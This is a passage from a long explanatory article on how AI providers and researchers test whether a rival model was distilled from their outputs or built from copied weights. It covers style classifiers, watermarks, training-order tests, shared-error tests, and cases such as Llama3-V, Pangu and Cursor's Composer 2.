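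To check the claim that a named company was behind the accounts, an auditor would also need the rule the provider used to group them, the number directly linked to that company, and the other candidates the provider considered. The provider could test its method on accounts whose owners the auditor already knows, such as a reseller, a university and a large software company. The share it wrongly labeled as distillers would be its false positive rate, which none of the disclosures includes. Logs from a second provider that had independently traced the same people would also help.

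That rate also matters to customers, because the agencies advise providers to subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. The Next Web notes that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Privacy is one good reason for providers not to publish raw logs. The exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi included names, email addresses and company data from those companies' users, many of whom did not know their requests had gone to Claude. An auditor bound to secrecy could read the logs without exposing these users.

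To establish that the rival trained on the provider's answers, the auditor would need to see the rival's records, above all a full inventory of its training data. The provider could convert each of its answers into a short digital fingerprint, and the auditor could search the training data for matches without showing either company the other's text. Exact matching would miss answers that the rival had reworded or translated, so finding no matches would not completely clear the rival, but a large number would be hard to explain innocently. Moonshot could use the same search to support its denial over K3.

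## Can tests on a model's answers show that it was trained on another model's outputs?

A provider that cannot see a rival's training data can still question the rival's model and study its answers. A familiar style, or a model that calls itself by a competitor's name, is weak evidence because a model can pick up both from ordinary web pages. The evidence is much stronger if the provider hid a statistical pattern in its own model's answers and later finds that pattern in the rival model's answers. Experiments published in 2026 show that this can work, but only on small models whose training data the experimenters controlled.

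### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

In an early example from *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face answered that it was called ChatGPT. Tian found in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) that a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, also called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

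A language model cannot look up who made it, and much of the web's writing about AI assistants is about ChatGPT. A model trained on thousands of pages in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may introduce itself the same way, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request.

An operator can also change which model a chatbot claims to be. Many services put a system prompt, an instruction that users do not see, ahead of each conversation. To study whether resellers serve the model they advertise, Tian tried the kind of system prompt that a dishonest reseller might write, and every substitute model then claimed to be the one it had replaced. A developer that had distilled ChatGPT could just as easily stop its model from calling itself ChatGPT, so a model that gives its correct name may still have been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

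The wrong name is evidence of distillation only to the extent that models trained on ChatGPT's answers give it more often than other models do. If 60% of distilled models and 30% of others gave it, an investigator who had put the chance of distillation at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should raise that estimate to 33% (odds of 1 to 2). Tian did not measure these two rates, and without them nobody can tell how much the 64% should change anyone's estimate.

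### The claim that 74% of DeepSeek's text matched OpenAI's style

In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that 74.2% of texts by DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's style. It said this indicated "a possible reliance" on OpenAI's model in training (Copyleaks, 2025). It added that if DeepSeek's low-cost method relied on unauthorised distillation, DeepSeek's claims might have misled the market and contributed to Nvidia's loss of $593 billion in value in one day.

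In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, on English texts from four families of models: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's. They attributed a text to a family only when all three classifiers agreed. On 200,000 test texts from the same four families, the classifiers failed to agree on about 1%, and the false positive rate was 0.04%. The researchers then used 13,000 prompts to collect answers from four other models, whose texts were not in the training data, and ran the same test on them.

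| Model that wrote the answers | Attributed to OpenAI | Attributed to Llama | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | 0.1% at most | 25.7% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 8.8% | 65% |
| phi-4 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The classifiers had no category for DeepSeek, so they could only match its answers to one of the four families or fail to agree. The 0.04% false positive rate measures how often the test attributed one family's texts to another, such as Gemini's to Claude. An accusation of distillation needs a different rate, which is how often the test attributes a model's texts to OpenAI when that model never trained on OpenAI's outputs. Three other models are far too few to estimate that rate, and the researchers did not know which of the three had trained on OpenAI's outputs. The test attributed about a third of Mixtral's texts to families Mixtral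 does not belong to.

Copyleaks also said its result for Microsoft's phi-4 confirmed that the model was trained independently. But Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that phi-4 trained on a substantial amount of synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generated. So the test may miss a model that trained on other models' outputs, as well as wrongly flag one that did not.

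Sun and colleagues tested more directly how a classifier labels answers from a model it has no category for. They collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and phi-4, left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five and used it to classify the missing model's answers. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, a higher share than Copyleaks reported for DeepSeek. Some of that may reflect real copying, since Musk has reportedly admitted that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs. But the classifier also tended strongly to attribute Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT.

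DeepSeek's closest match changed with the list of candidates. With phi-4 on the list, the classifier attributed 76% of DeepSeek's answers to phi-4 rather than to ChatGPT. Microsoft's phi-4 report and DeepSeek's V3 both came out in December 2024, so V3 almost certainly did not learn from phi-4. A classifier trained on both ChatGPT and DeepSeek told them apart with 97.2% accuracy. This shows that the two styles are distinct, but DeepSeek could still have learned from ChatGPT, because a student model can learn from a teacher and still write differently.

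*A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead found DeepSeek's output most similar to Gemini's and Claude's. It compared the models on classifying short texts and citations, so it did not measure prose style. The 74% figure came from an early test that measured resemblance only to the models it included.

### How a style spreads without deliberate distillation

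Models inherit style from the models whose outputs they train on. Sun and colleagues took two models that had only been pretrained, one from Meta and one from Google, and trained both on UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% of the time afterward, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, they trained two copies of one Qwen model, each on a different teacher model's answers. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

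Anyone can download UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT outputs, so a developer could give its model ChatGPT's habits without opening an OpenAI account. This is still training on another model's outputs, but OpenAI's logs would show only whoever made the collection. Developers may also train on chatbot text unintentionally, because the web is a main source of pretraining data and now contains many answers copied from chatbots.

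Public web pages could supply a model with a large volume of another model's answers. If one in 10,000 of K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens came from ChatGPT answers on such pages, a share invented here for illustration, K2 would have seen about 1.5 billion tokens of them. The American agencies' accusation against Z.ai also concerns billions of tokens. Carefully chosen answers probably teach a model more than the same amount of scattered web text, which Sun and colleagues did not test. But a classifier that detects only style cannot tell which of the two a model trained on.

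Each model's characteristic words and phrases help explain why style passes so easily from one model to another. Even after Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, a classifier identified which of five models had written it 88.9% of the time. Characteristic wording included "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to the text" for Claude. A student model can learn such wording without gaining any of its teacher's skill at mathematics or programming.

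A fair style test must also control the earlier turns of the conversation. When Tian had one model write the opening turns and another continue, the second model's style moved towards the first's. A classifier trained to detect when DeepSeek had replaced Claude Sonnet succeeded 97% of the time when DeepSeek wrote the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time when DeepSeek took over from Claude. Pasting ChatGPT's answers into a conversation before measuring the suspect model's style will therefore exaggerate its resemblance to ChatGPT.

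If Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a tester using their services might be examining Claude's answers. Testers can avoid this by running a model's published weights on their own computers.

### A hidden pattern and its test

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's answers as the model writes them. Readers are not meant to notice it. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known design in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to select a random-looking part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, so the model chooses green tokens more often.

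If the model rates one green and one red token as equally likely, adding 2 to the green token's score raises its probability from 50% to 88%. If the model is almost certain of the next word, as in the middle of a famous name, the same addition changes very little. This is why watermarks are weaker in factual answers, as Bitton and colleagues also mention.

To test a text, the owner uses the key to reconstruct each green list and counts how many tokens fall on theirs. Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on each list, T the number of tokens in the text and g the number of green ones. A text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that average:

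z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 1,000 tokens contains 560 green ones. The expected number is 500 and the standard deviation is √250, or 15.8, so z is 60/15.8, about 3.8. Chance alone would produce a z at least this high in about one text in 13,000. The same 56% share in a text of 100 tokens gives a z of only 1.2, and chance alone would produce a z at least that high in more than one text in ten. The test therefore needs long texts or many short ones.

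### Why a student picks up the pattern

In training, a student model learns to predict its teacher's next token. The teacher's software uses the same green list whenever the same few tokens come before a choice, so the student sees green tokens there more often than in normal text. The student learns this preference without the key, even if its developer doesn't know the pattern exists. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens, although the student's pattern is fainter than the teacher's.

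The owner can then test the student directly. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, feed it n passages and record how much probability it gives to green tokens as the next word. If g is now the average of those probabilities, the chance that an innocent model would score so high is at most:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With 1,000 passages, an average of 0.56 and γ of 0.5, the formula gives exp(−7.2), or about 1 in 1,300. This is more conservative than the z test, which gave 1 in 13,000 for similar numbers. An inherited pattern is faint, so detecting it can take many more passages. If the student favours green tokens by only one percentage point, the owner needs about 35,000 to bring p down to 1 in 1,000. Each passage must end in a different pair of tokens, because passages with the same ending share a green list, and including both would count the same coincidence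 twice. If the rival has not published its weights, the owner has to sample tokens from the model's answers, which takes more queries for the same certainty.

Because the owner picks the watermark key at random, a model that wasn't trained on marked text should not favour the key's green lists, however closely its style resembles that of the owner's model. A watermark therefore avoids the main weakness of style tests. But customers publish marked answers on the web, where other developers can collect them, so the pattern shows that a model was trained on marked text but not how its developer got that text. A provider could narrow down the source by marking only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, with a separate key for each group of accounts.

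### Choosing words that a student will learn

Raising every green token's score equally leads a model into odd word choices. It also wastes much of the effect on words that a student is unlikely to learn. Xu and colleagues addressed both problems with a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. Their software raises each green token's score in proportion to how likely the proxy thinks it is, and lowers the scores of red tokens in the same way:

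change in score ∝ q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for a red one

Here q is the probability the proxy gives the token, and L is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a rise of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.005. The older method would raise both equally.

The researchers compared the two methods on 7,473 school mathematics problems. A teacher model with 7 billion weights answered the problems with a hidden pattern, and a student model with 3 billion weights trained on those answers. The researchers then tested the student on answers it had not seen. They did this 100 times with each method and also trained 100 students on unmarked answers. In the hardest version, the student and the proxy came from different model families, and the tester could see only the student's answers.

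In that version, the new method identified 55% of the students trained on marked answers without flagging any of the 100 clean ones, while the older method identified 24%. With no errors in 100 trials, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-off after seeing the results, which is usual when comparing methods, but an investigator would have to set it beforehand.

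The hidden pattern lowered the quality of the teacher's answers. In this comparison, the teacher solved 67% of the problems with the new method and 66% with the older one, but around 80% with weaker patterns. No provider would accept such a loss for ordinary customers. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only their answers to requests they suspect come from distillers, but a distiller's training data would then mix marked and unmarked answers. Both methods became weaker as the share of marked answers fell, and neither gave much evidence of distillation when that share was small.

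### A pattern in how answers end

Another approach puts the signal in the structure of sentences, so that it can survive rewording. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called PROSE. The model's owner picks a subject, such as mathematics, and a private set of structures for concluding sentences, which might include a particular way of relating a calculation to its result. The owner then trains the model to end its answers on that subject with these structures, and includes ordinary examples on other subjects to keep the model from using them there.

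To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 ordinary questions about the subject and counts the conclusions that have a private structure. The researchers allowed for up to 2.95% of an unmarked model's conclusions matching by accident. They then set the threshold high enough that an innocent model should cross it no more than once in 1,000 tests:

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) = 2.95 + 18.6 ≈ 22

In the distillation experiment, a student model was trained on the marked model's answers to 1,000 questions. When all of the questions came from a general collection, the test did not detect the distillation. When 50 of them (5%) were mathematics problems, 57 of the student's 100 conclusions matched, well above the threshold of 22. With a larger share of mathematics problems, the count levelled off at about 90. Five earlier methods failed on the same task at every share of mathematics problems.

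This is a strong result for such a small amount of marked material, and a rival copying a model's mathematical ability would probably collect far more than 50 problems. The evidence that the test avoids false positives is weaker. It flagged none of the three unmarked base models the researchers checked, but even a test that wrongly flagged 60% of such models would clear all three about one time in 16. The calculated false-positive limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only if accidental matches stay under 2.95% for every model not trained on the marked outputs. Unlike a random green list, these structures are natural ways to finish an answer, so a model whose training data happened to favour them could exceed that figure. A copy of the marked weights would also test positive, so a positive result alone does not prove distillation.

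### Marks inside a mixture-of-experts model

Software that adds a watermark as a model runs is no help once someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can run the model without it. te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, therefore put the watermark in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model. In each of three late layers, they retrained one expert, chosen by a secret key, to favour tokens on a green list. To check a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model, notes where those experts would have been active, and counts the green-list tokens that follow.

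To test distillation, te Lintelo and colleagues had two marked teachers each continue 40,000 short passages from the web, with up to 512 tokens per continuation. They then trained Llama-3-8B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, on each teacher's output. The test flagged 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's. For two control students trained on the answers of unmarked teachers, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts, above the intended 1%. The researchers therefore advise owners to include students distilled from unmarked teachers when they set their thresholds.

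These are rates for single texts, but an investigator would test many texts from the same model. Suppose the investigator accused any model with at least 10 flagged texts out of 100. A clean model with a 1.4% rate would be wrongly accused less than once in 500,000 tests if its texts were independent. But texts from one model share its habits. When clean models always chose their most likely next token, the test wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of their texts. At that rate, about one clean model in 20 would reach 10 flags. Collecting more texts reduces random error but does not correct a threshold that is wrong for the kind of text the suspect model produces.

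Rewording also weakens the pattern. When another model paraphrased marked texts, the test detected 34.9% of those from one teacher and 57% of those from the other. Te Lintelo and colleagues paraphrased finished texts rather than training data, but a distiller could reword a teacher's answers before training on them. It would have to run a second model over everything it had collected.

All of these methods require the owner to act before sending out answers, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek trained V3 on answers that OpenAI sent out unmarked in 2024. The students in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights and usually learned from marked answers alone, whereas Moonshot's K2 has about a trillion weights and trained mostly on other material. To learn how much of a pattern survives, researchers would have to repeat the tests at that scale and after the later stages of reinforcement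 learning.

### Testing for particular texts

Membership inference tests whether particular texts were in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learns from, so an investigator compares how well the model predicts the texts in question and similar texts that it cannot have seen.

Testing whether a model was trained on a particular text works badly on large language models, though it would seem ideal for detecting distillation. Xu and colleagues cite two studies in which most methods did little better than chance on pretraining data. One reason is that a single text among trillions of tokens leaves very little trace, and a good model also predicts many unseen texts well. Asking the model to repeat a text is no better, because models often fail to reproduce texts they were trained on and sometimes complete texts that weren't in their training data.

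Unlike other investigators, a provider with usage logs knows exactly which answers it sent to the suspect accounts. It can have its model answer the same questions again and keep the new answers private. The two sets then differ only by chance and by whether the rival could have trained on them. Suppose a test could pick the sent answer out of each pair 52% of the time. Over 1,000 pairs, that would be 520 correct, only 1.3 standard deviations above guessing. Over 100,000 pairs, it would be more than 12 standard deviations above. The provider would normally need the rival's weights to run such a test, since most services return only text and not the probability of every word.

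The logs would also strengthen a watermark test. Xu and colleagues found a much clearer pattern when they tested student models on the marked answers used in training instead of on new ones. They consider this test less practical because an owner usually lacks the student's training data, but a provider that had identified a distiller's accounts would already have much of it.

### Testing 200 models

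Screening many models is difficult for the same reason as screening many customer accounts: few of those screened have copied. Suppose a provider tests 200 models, 4 of which trained on its outputs, and the test catches 80% of those 4 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it would flag about three models that trained on the provider's outputs and two that did not.

- It flags 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 of the models that copied, on average.
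- It flags 0.01 × 196 = 1.96 of the innocent ones.

Only 62% of flagged models (3.2 of every 5.16) would have trained on the provider's outputs. If only one of the 200 models had, the figure would fall to 29%. Searching for more patterns would also lead to more false accusations. If five providers each tested all 200 models, they would make about 1,000 checks and could expect nearly 10 false accusations in total.

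A stricter threshold helps more than a more sensitive test. If the provider cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and caught only 60% of the models that had copied, about 99% of its flags would be correct. If the test uses a secret key, the provider can check the false positive rate by repeating the test on the same suspect with thousands of keys it never used, which should produce false positives at the stated rate. A style classifier can't be checked this way, because the provider can't generate random replacements for ChatGPT as it can for a key.

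The starting odds also change if the provider tests only a company that its usage logs already implicate. If, based on the logs, there were a 50% chance that the company had trained on the provider's answers, a positive result from the original test, with its 1% false positive rate, would raise that probability to about 99%.

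## Can tests show that one model's weights descend from another's?

Tests can show that a developer built its model from a copy of somebody else's weights, and the best of them let the investigator calculate the exact risk of a false accusation. Starting from another model's weights saves most of the cost of pretraining. It is often legal, because many developers release their weights for others to build on, but developers who start this way don't always admit it. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The site's field for naming a model's parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. Earlier researchers cited in *modelDNA* found that more than 60% of the models had no documented parent.

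### Independence as the starting assumption

In a lineage test, the tester tries to disprove the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the two developers trained their models independently. The tester measures how much the models resemble each other and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least that much resemblance if they had been trained independently. A very small p-value is a reason to reject independence.

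It is hard to know how much two independently trained models will resemble each other. Some resemblance is normal because most developers train similar designs on much of the same web text, and a tester who underestimates it may accuse innocent developers. A watermark avoids this problem because its key is random. Lineage tests can use another random choice that developers already make, the order in which they shuffle their data before training.

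### Finding the training order in a suspect model

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's memory of its training data to a palimpsest, a parchment that a scribe has scraped and reused but that still shows traces of the old writing. A model memorizes recent passages slightly better than older ones, so its weights hold a faint record of the order in which it was trained on them. Another developer that copies the weights also copies this record.

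Suppose Alder suspects that Birch built its model on Alder's weights. The test has four steps:

1. Alder draws a random sample of passages from its training data and looks up when its own model saw each one.
2. It runs the passages through Birch's model and records how probable that model finds each of them.
3. It subtracts the score that an unrelated reference model gives the same passage, because some passages are easier for every model to predict.
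4. It ranks the passages by adjusted score and by position in training, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two rankings.

If Birch started from Alder's weights, the passages that Alder's model saw later should score slightly higher, and ρ will be positive. If Birch trained independently, its model can't depend on how Alder shuffled its data, so ρ will differ from zero only by chance.

The shuffle also makes the p-value exact. Alder could scramble the recorded positions 999 times and recalculate ρ each time. If Birch's model is independent, the true order is just one more random order, so the probability that it gives the highest ρ of all 1,000 is exactly 1 in 1,000. This holds whatever text either company trained on. In practice the researchers use a formula that gives the same answer without the scrambling. For n passages, they compare

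t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

with a standard statistical table. The correlations they found were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. With a ρ of 0.02 and 10,000 passages, t is 2.0 and the p-value is about 2%, which is too weak for an accusation. With 100,000 passages, the same ρ gives a t of 6.3 and a p-value of about 1 in 8 billion.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million for all but six of them. They also tested models that had gone through much more pretraining, and tried to identify the source from a model's text alone.

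| What they tested | Tokens examined | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia | 6.4 million each | At most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of them |
| OLMo after another 544 billion tokens of training | 64 million | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo-1.7 after another 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million | Below 10⁻⁴ |
| Text written by a Pythia model | 6.4 million | 0.002 (median) |
| Text written by an OLMo 2 model, compared with versions that saw the last 1% of the data in another order | 640 | 0.001 (median) |

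The figure of 6.4 million tokens comes from the paper's appendix, which describes 100,000 passages of 64 tokens. The main text gives 100,000 tokens, so the number of tokens used in the Pythia tests is uncertain by a factor of 64. Results from the very short sample in the last row were unreliable, since a quarter of the trials gave p-values of 0.06 or more. To test short samples, the owner must also repeat the end of its own training run several times with the data in different orders, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

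The test unexpectedly showed that EleutherAI had probably mislabelled a Pythia model it had released. EleutherAI described the training data for the model, which has 2.8 billion weights, as a text collection with the duplicates removed. But what the model had memorized matched the order of the text in the original collection, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Three of the models that largely escaped detection were small, and later training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. A developer could therefore hide where a model came from by damaging it, but that would defeat the purpose of copying it.

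Normally only the source model's owner can run this test, because it needs the training data in order, and most companies keep that secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider can check the result. The outsider would also need proof that the order is genuine, because a dishonest accuser could measure the suspect model's scores and then write a false training log to match them. Lodging a digital fingerprint of the log with a third party at the time of training would prevent this.

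A small p-value shows that Birch's model depends on Alder's training run, and copied weights are the obvious explanation. But text written by Alder's model also carries traces of the order, as the last two rows of the table show, and training on an enormous amount of that text might pass some of the trace on. The experiments don't settle how strong that effect would be, because all the derived models started from the source's weights.

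### Comparing wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test that needs only 160 short answers from the suspect model and no training log. The name comes from the method scholars use to work out which manuscript was copied from which, based on the variants that copyists passed on.

Their software starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and asks the source model each one with the options in four different orders. It keeps a question if the source picks the same wrong option more than half the time and an unrelated model does not usually pick that option too. It then selects 40 of these, favouring those where the source is most confident in its wrong answer. The tester asks the suspect model the same 40 questions, again in four orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source's wrong answers.

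Shared wrong answers are better evidence of descent than shared right ones because good models agree on the right ones anyway. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-trained version chose the same option on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, while an unrelated Qwen model agreed with it on 21. On the 40 selected questions, the first pair agreed on 39 and the unrelated model agreed on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

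Zhang and colleagues tested 56 public models in seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With the threshold set to allow a 1% false positive rate, *Stemma* found 87.8% of the related pairs, while the best of four earlier methods found 19.4%. Much of that gap arose because the testers had to phrase questions differently for different kinds of model. With identical phrasing, *Stemma* found 89.8% and the best earlier method found 81.6%.

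A 1% false positive rate in this benchmark means about seven wrong matches among 672 unrelated pairs, so a few unusual models could move the threshold a good deal. This rate is a much weaker guarantee than a p-value of 1 in 100 million, and it holds only for suspects that resemble the models in the benchmark. The score is high whether the suspect came from the source, the source came from the suspect, or both came from a third model, so an investigator needs release dates to tell who copied whom.

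Zhang and colleagues advise against using their score as the only basis for an accusation. They also assume that the suspect model's developer has not tried to evade the test, although anyone can download MMLU and train a model to answer it differently. An accuser can manipulate some tests too. *SELF* (2025), a paper proposing a different lineage test, used specially chosen inputs to make Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look related to Meta's Llama2-7B under an earlier method, without changing either model. A fair tester should therefore commit to the questions before seeing the suspect model's answers.

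### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

On 29 May 2024, Stanford undergraduates Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg and University of Southern California graduate Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images as well as text. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* reports their claim that a model trained for less than $500 could match leading commercial models. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub soon posted a long list of similarities between Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from ModelBest, a Chinese start-up linked to Tsinghua University.

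Some of the similarities were weak evidence that one model's weights came from the other's. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. But anyone could download MiniCPM's files, and a matching configuration shows only a shared design. As their names suggest, both models were also built on Meta's Llama 3, so their language layers would have been related even if neither team had seen the other's work.

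The strongest evidence concerned the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. The Tsinghua team had scanned the slips and labelled the characters one by one to train its model to read them. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, told Xinhua that the team had never published this data. Yet SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua model.

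Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct readings, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a copy always repeats the original's readings, while a separately trained model reads each character correctly 90% of the time. Ten shared correct readings are then only 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9, times as likely if one model copied the other as if the two were trained separately. If a separately trained model would make exactly the same mistake on a given character one time in five, ten shared mistakes are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, times as likely if one model copied the other.

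The strength of this argument depends on how rarely separate models make the same mistake. If ten characters were so worn that any model would misread each one the same way 80% of the time, ten shared mistakes would be only about nine times as likely with copying as without it. Two models can also learn the same error from the same faulty public labels. Liu said the data was private, which would rule that out if true. He had a direct interest in the dispute, but the accused did not contest the main charge.

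Shared errors alone cannot distinguish copied weights from distillation, since a student model can learn its teacher's mistakes. But a small team would have had little reason to query MiniCPM about an ancient script, and the matching files pointed to direct reuse. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* adds that the differences between the two sets of weights followed a bell curve centred near zero, as they would if somebody had added random noise to a copy. However, this report is second-hand, and nobody appears to have checked the measurement independently.

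The case ended within a week. The developers hid the model, and Sharma and Garg conceded that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's and apologised for not checking the originality of the work. ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024) reports their claim that Aljadery had written the code and that they could no longer reach him. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, publicly condemned the copying. No court or neutral examiner ruled on the weights, so the evidence of copying is the shared errors, the matching files and the apology.

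### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the 72 billion weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a paper under six names, sets out the argument. It accuses Huawei of "upcycling", which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by reusing its weights and training it further.

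Yoon and colleagues compared models using the standard deviation of their weights, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. They calculated it for each of the four large weight matrices in every layer's attention mechanism, which gives four curves running from the model's first layer to its last. They then rescaled the curves and measured how closely Pangu's followed Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

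They also showed that the curves change little in known cases of reuse. An Nvidia model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same curves as its parent. So did Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly built from the weights of a smaller Qwen model. We would therefore expect a high correlation if Huawei had done what they allege.

The test's weakness is that it doesn't establish how likely such a correlation is without copying. Yoon and colleagues give no false positive rate, and their twelve models make only 66 pairs, many of which compare one Qwen model with another. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which they attribute to normal variation between models that share training methods and infrastructure. If separately trained models from one company can reach 0.9, then the 0.927 correlation between models from two companies could partly reflect similar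 design and training settings. Yoon and colleagues describe the curves as reflecting a model's architecture and training procedure as well as its history.

The usual p-value for a correlation would exaggerate the evidence too, because it treats every layer as independent, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Suppose the curves have 48 points. If those points were independent, a correlation of 0.927 would have a p-value far below one in a billion billion. If they held only as much information as five independent points, the p-value would be about 1%, which is weak evidence when there are thousands of pairs of models to compare.

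Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had developed and trained Pangu independently on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had referenced other open-source code according to the relevant standards. The admission about code is compatible with the denial, because using Alibaba's published code would not make the weights a copy.

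HonestAGI's analysis and Huawei's denial are both hard to check. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder reported that an archived copy survived. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* describes further allegations from whistle-blowers, but Alibaba owns that newspaper. Huawei had a reason to deny reuse even if it had happened, because it wanted to show that its chips could train a competitive model.

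A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir still treated the question as unresolved and complained that no neutral party had been able to rerun the analysis. Their own tool combines the weight-spread curves with three other comparisons and reports a match only when the combined probability reaches 90%. In a trial on public models with documented parents, it identified all 13 derived models and matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. With that sample size, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. The trial did not include Pangu.

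One of their other comparisons is much more decisive when it works. It compares the weights at the same positions in both models, scoring identical weights 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A compressed copy of the French developer Mistral's 7-billion-weight model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The comparison requires matrices of the same size, and a copier can defeat it by rearranging the model's internal units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Yoon and colleagues compared only the spread of the weights, which stays the same after such rearrangement but separates unrelated models less sharply.

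Alibaba could run the training-order test on Pangu because it knows the order of Qwen's training data. Pangu would be a hard case, though, because its documentation describes training on 13 trillion tokens, nearly six times the longest stretch of further training that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested. Until somebody runs a test with a known false positive rate, the correlation is a good reason to investigate Huawei's claim of independence but not enough to reject it.

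### A case that the developer confirmed

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Users spotted references to Moonshot's Kimi and pressed the company, which then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Dataconomy quotes Moonshot's reply that Cursor had used the model through "an authorized commercial partnership" with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. One of Cursor's founders said that not mentioning Kimi in the announcement was "a miss".

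Two companies with different interests agreed on the facts, which establishes the lineage more firmly than the statistics did for Pangu. Descent does not prove wrongdoing, though. A lineage test on Composer 2 could at best have shown that Cursor used Moonshot's weights, and only the contract shows that Cursor was allowed to use them.

Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from its own training. Composer 2 is therefore a useful check on whether lineage tests can identify a parent model after heavy retraining. Investigators need cases like this, where the parent is known, to measure how often a test misses a real descendant.

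### Why a copied recipe passes

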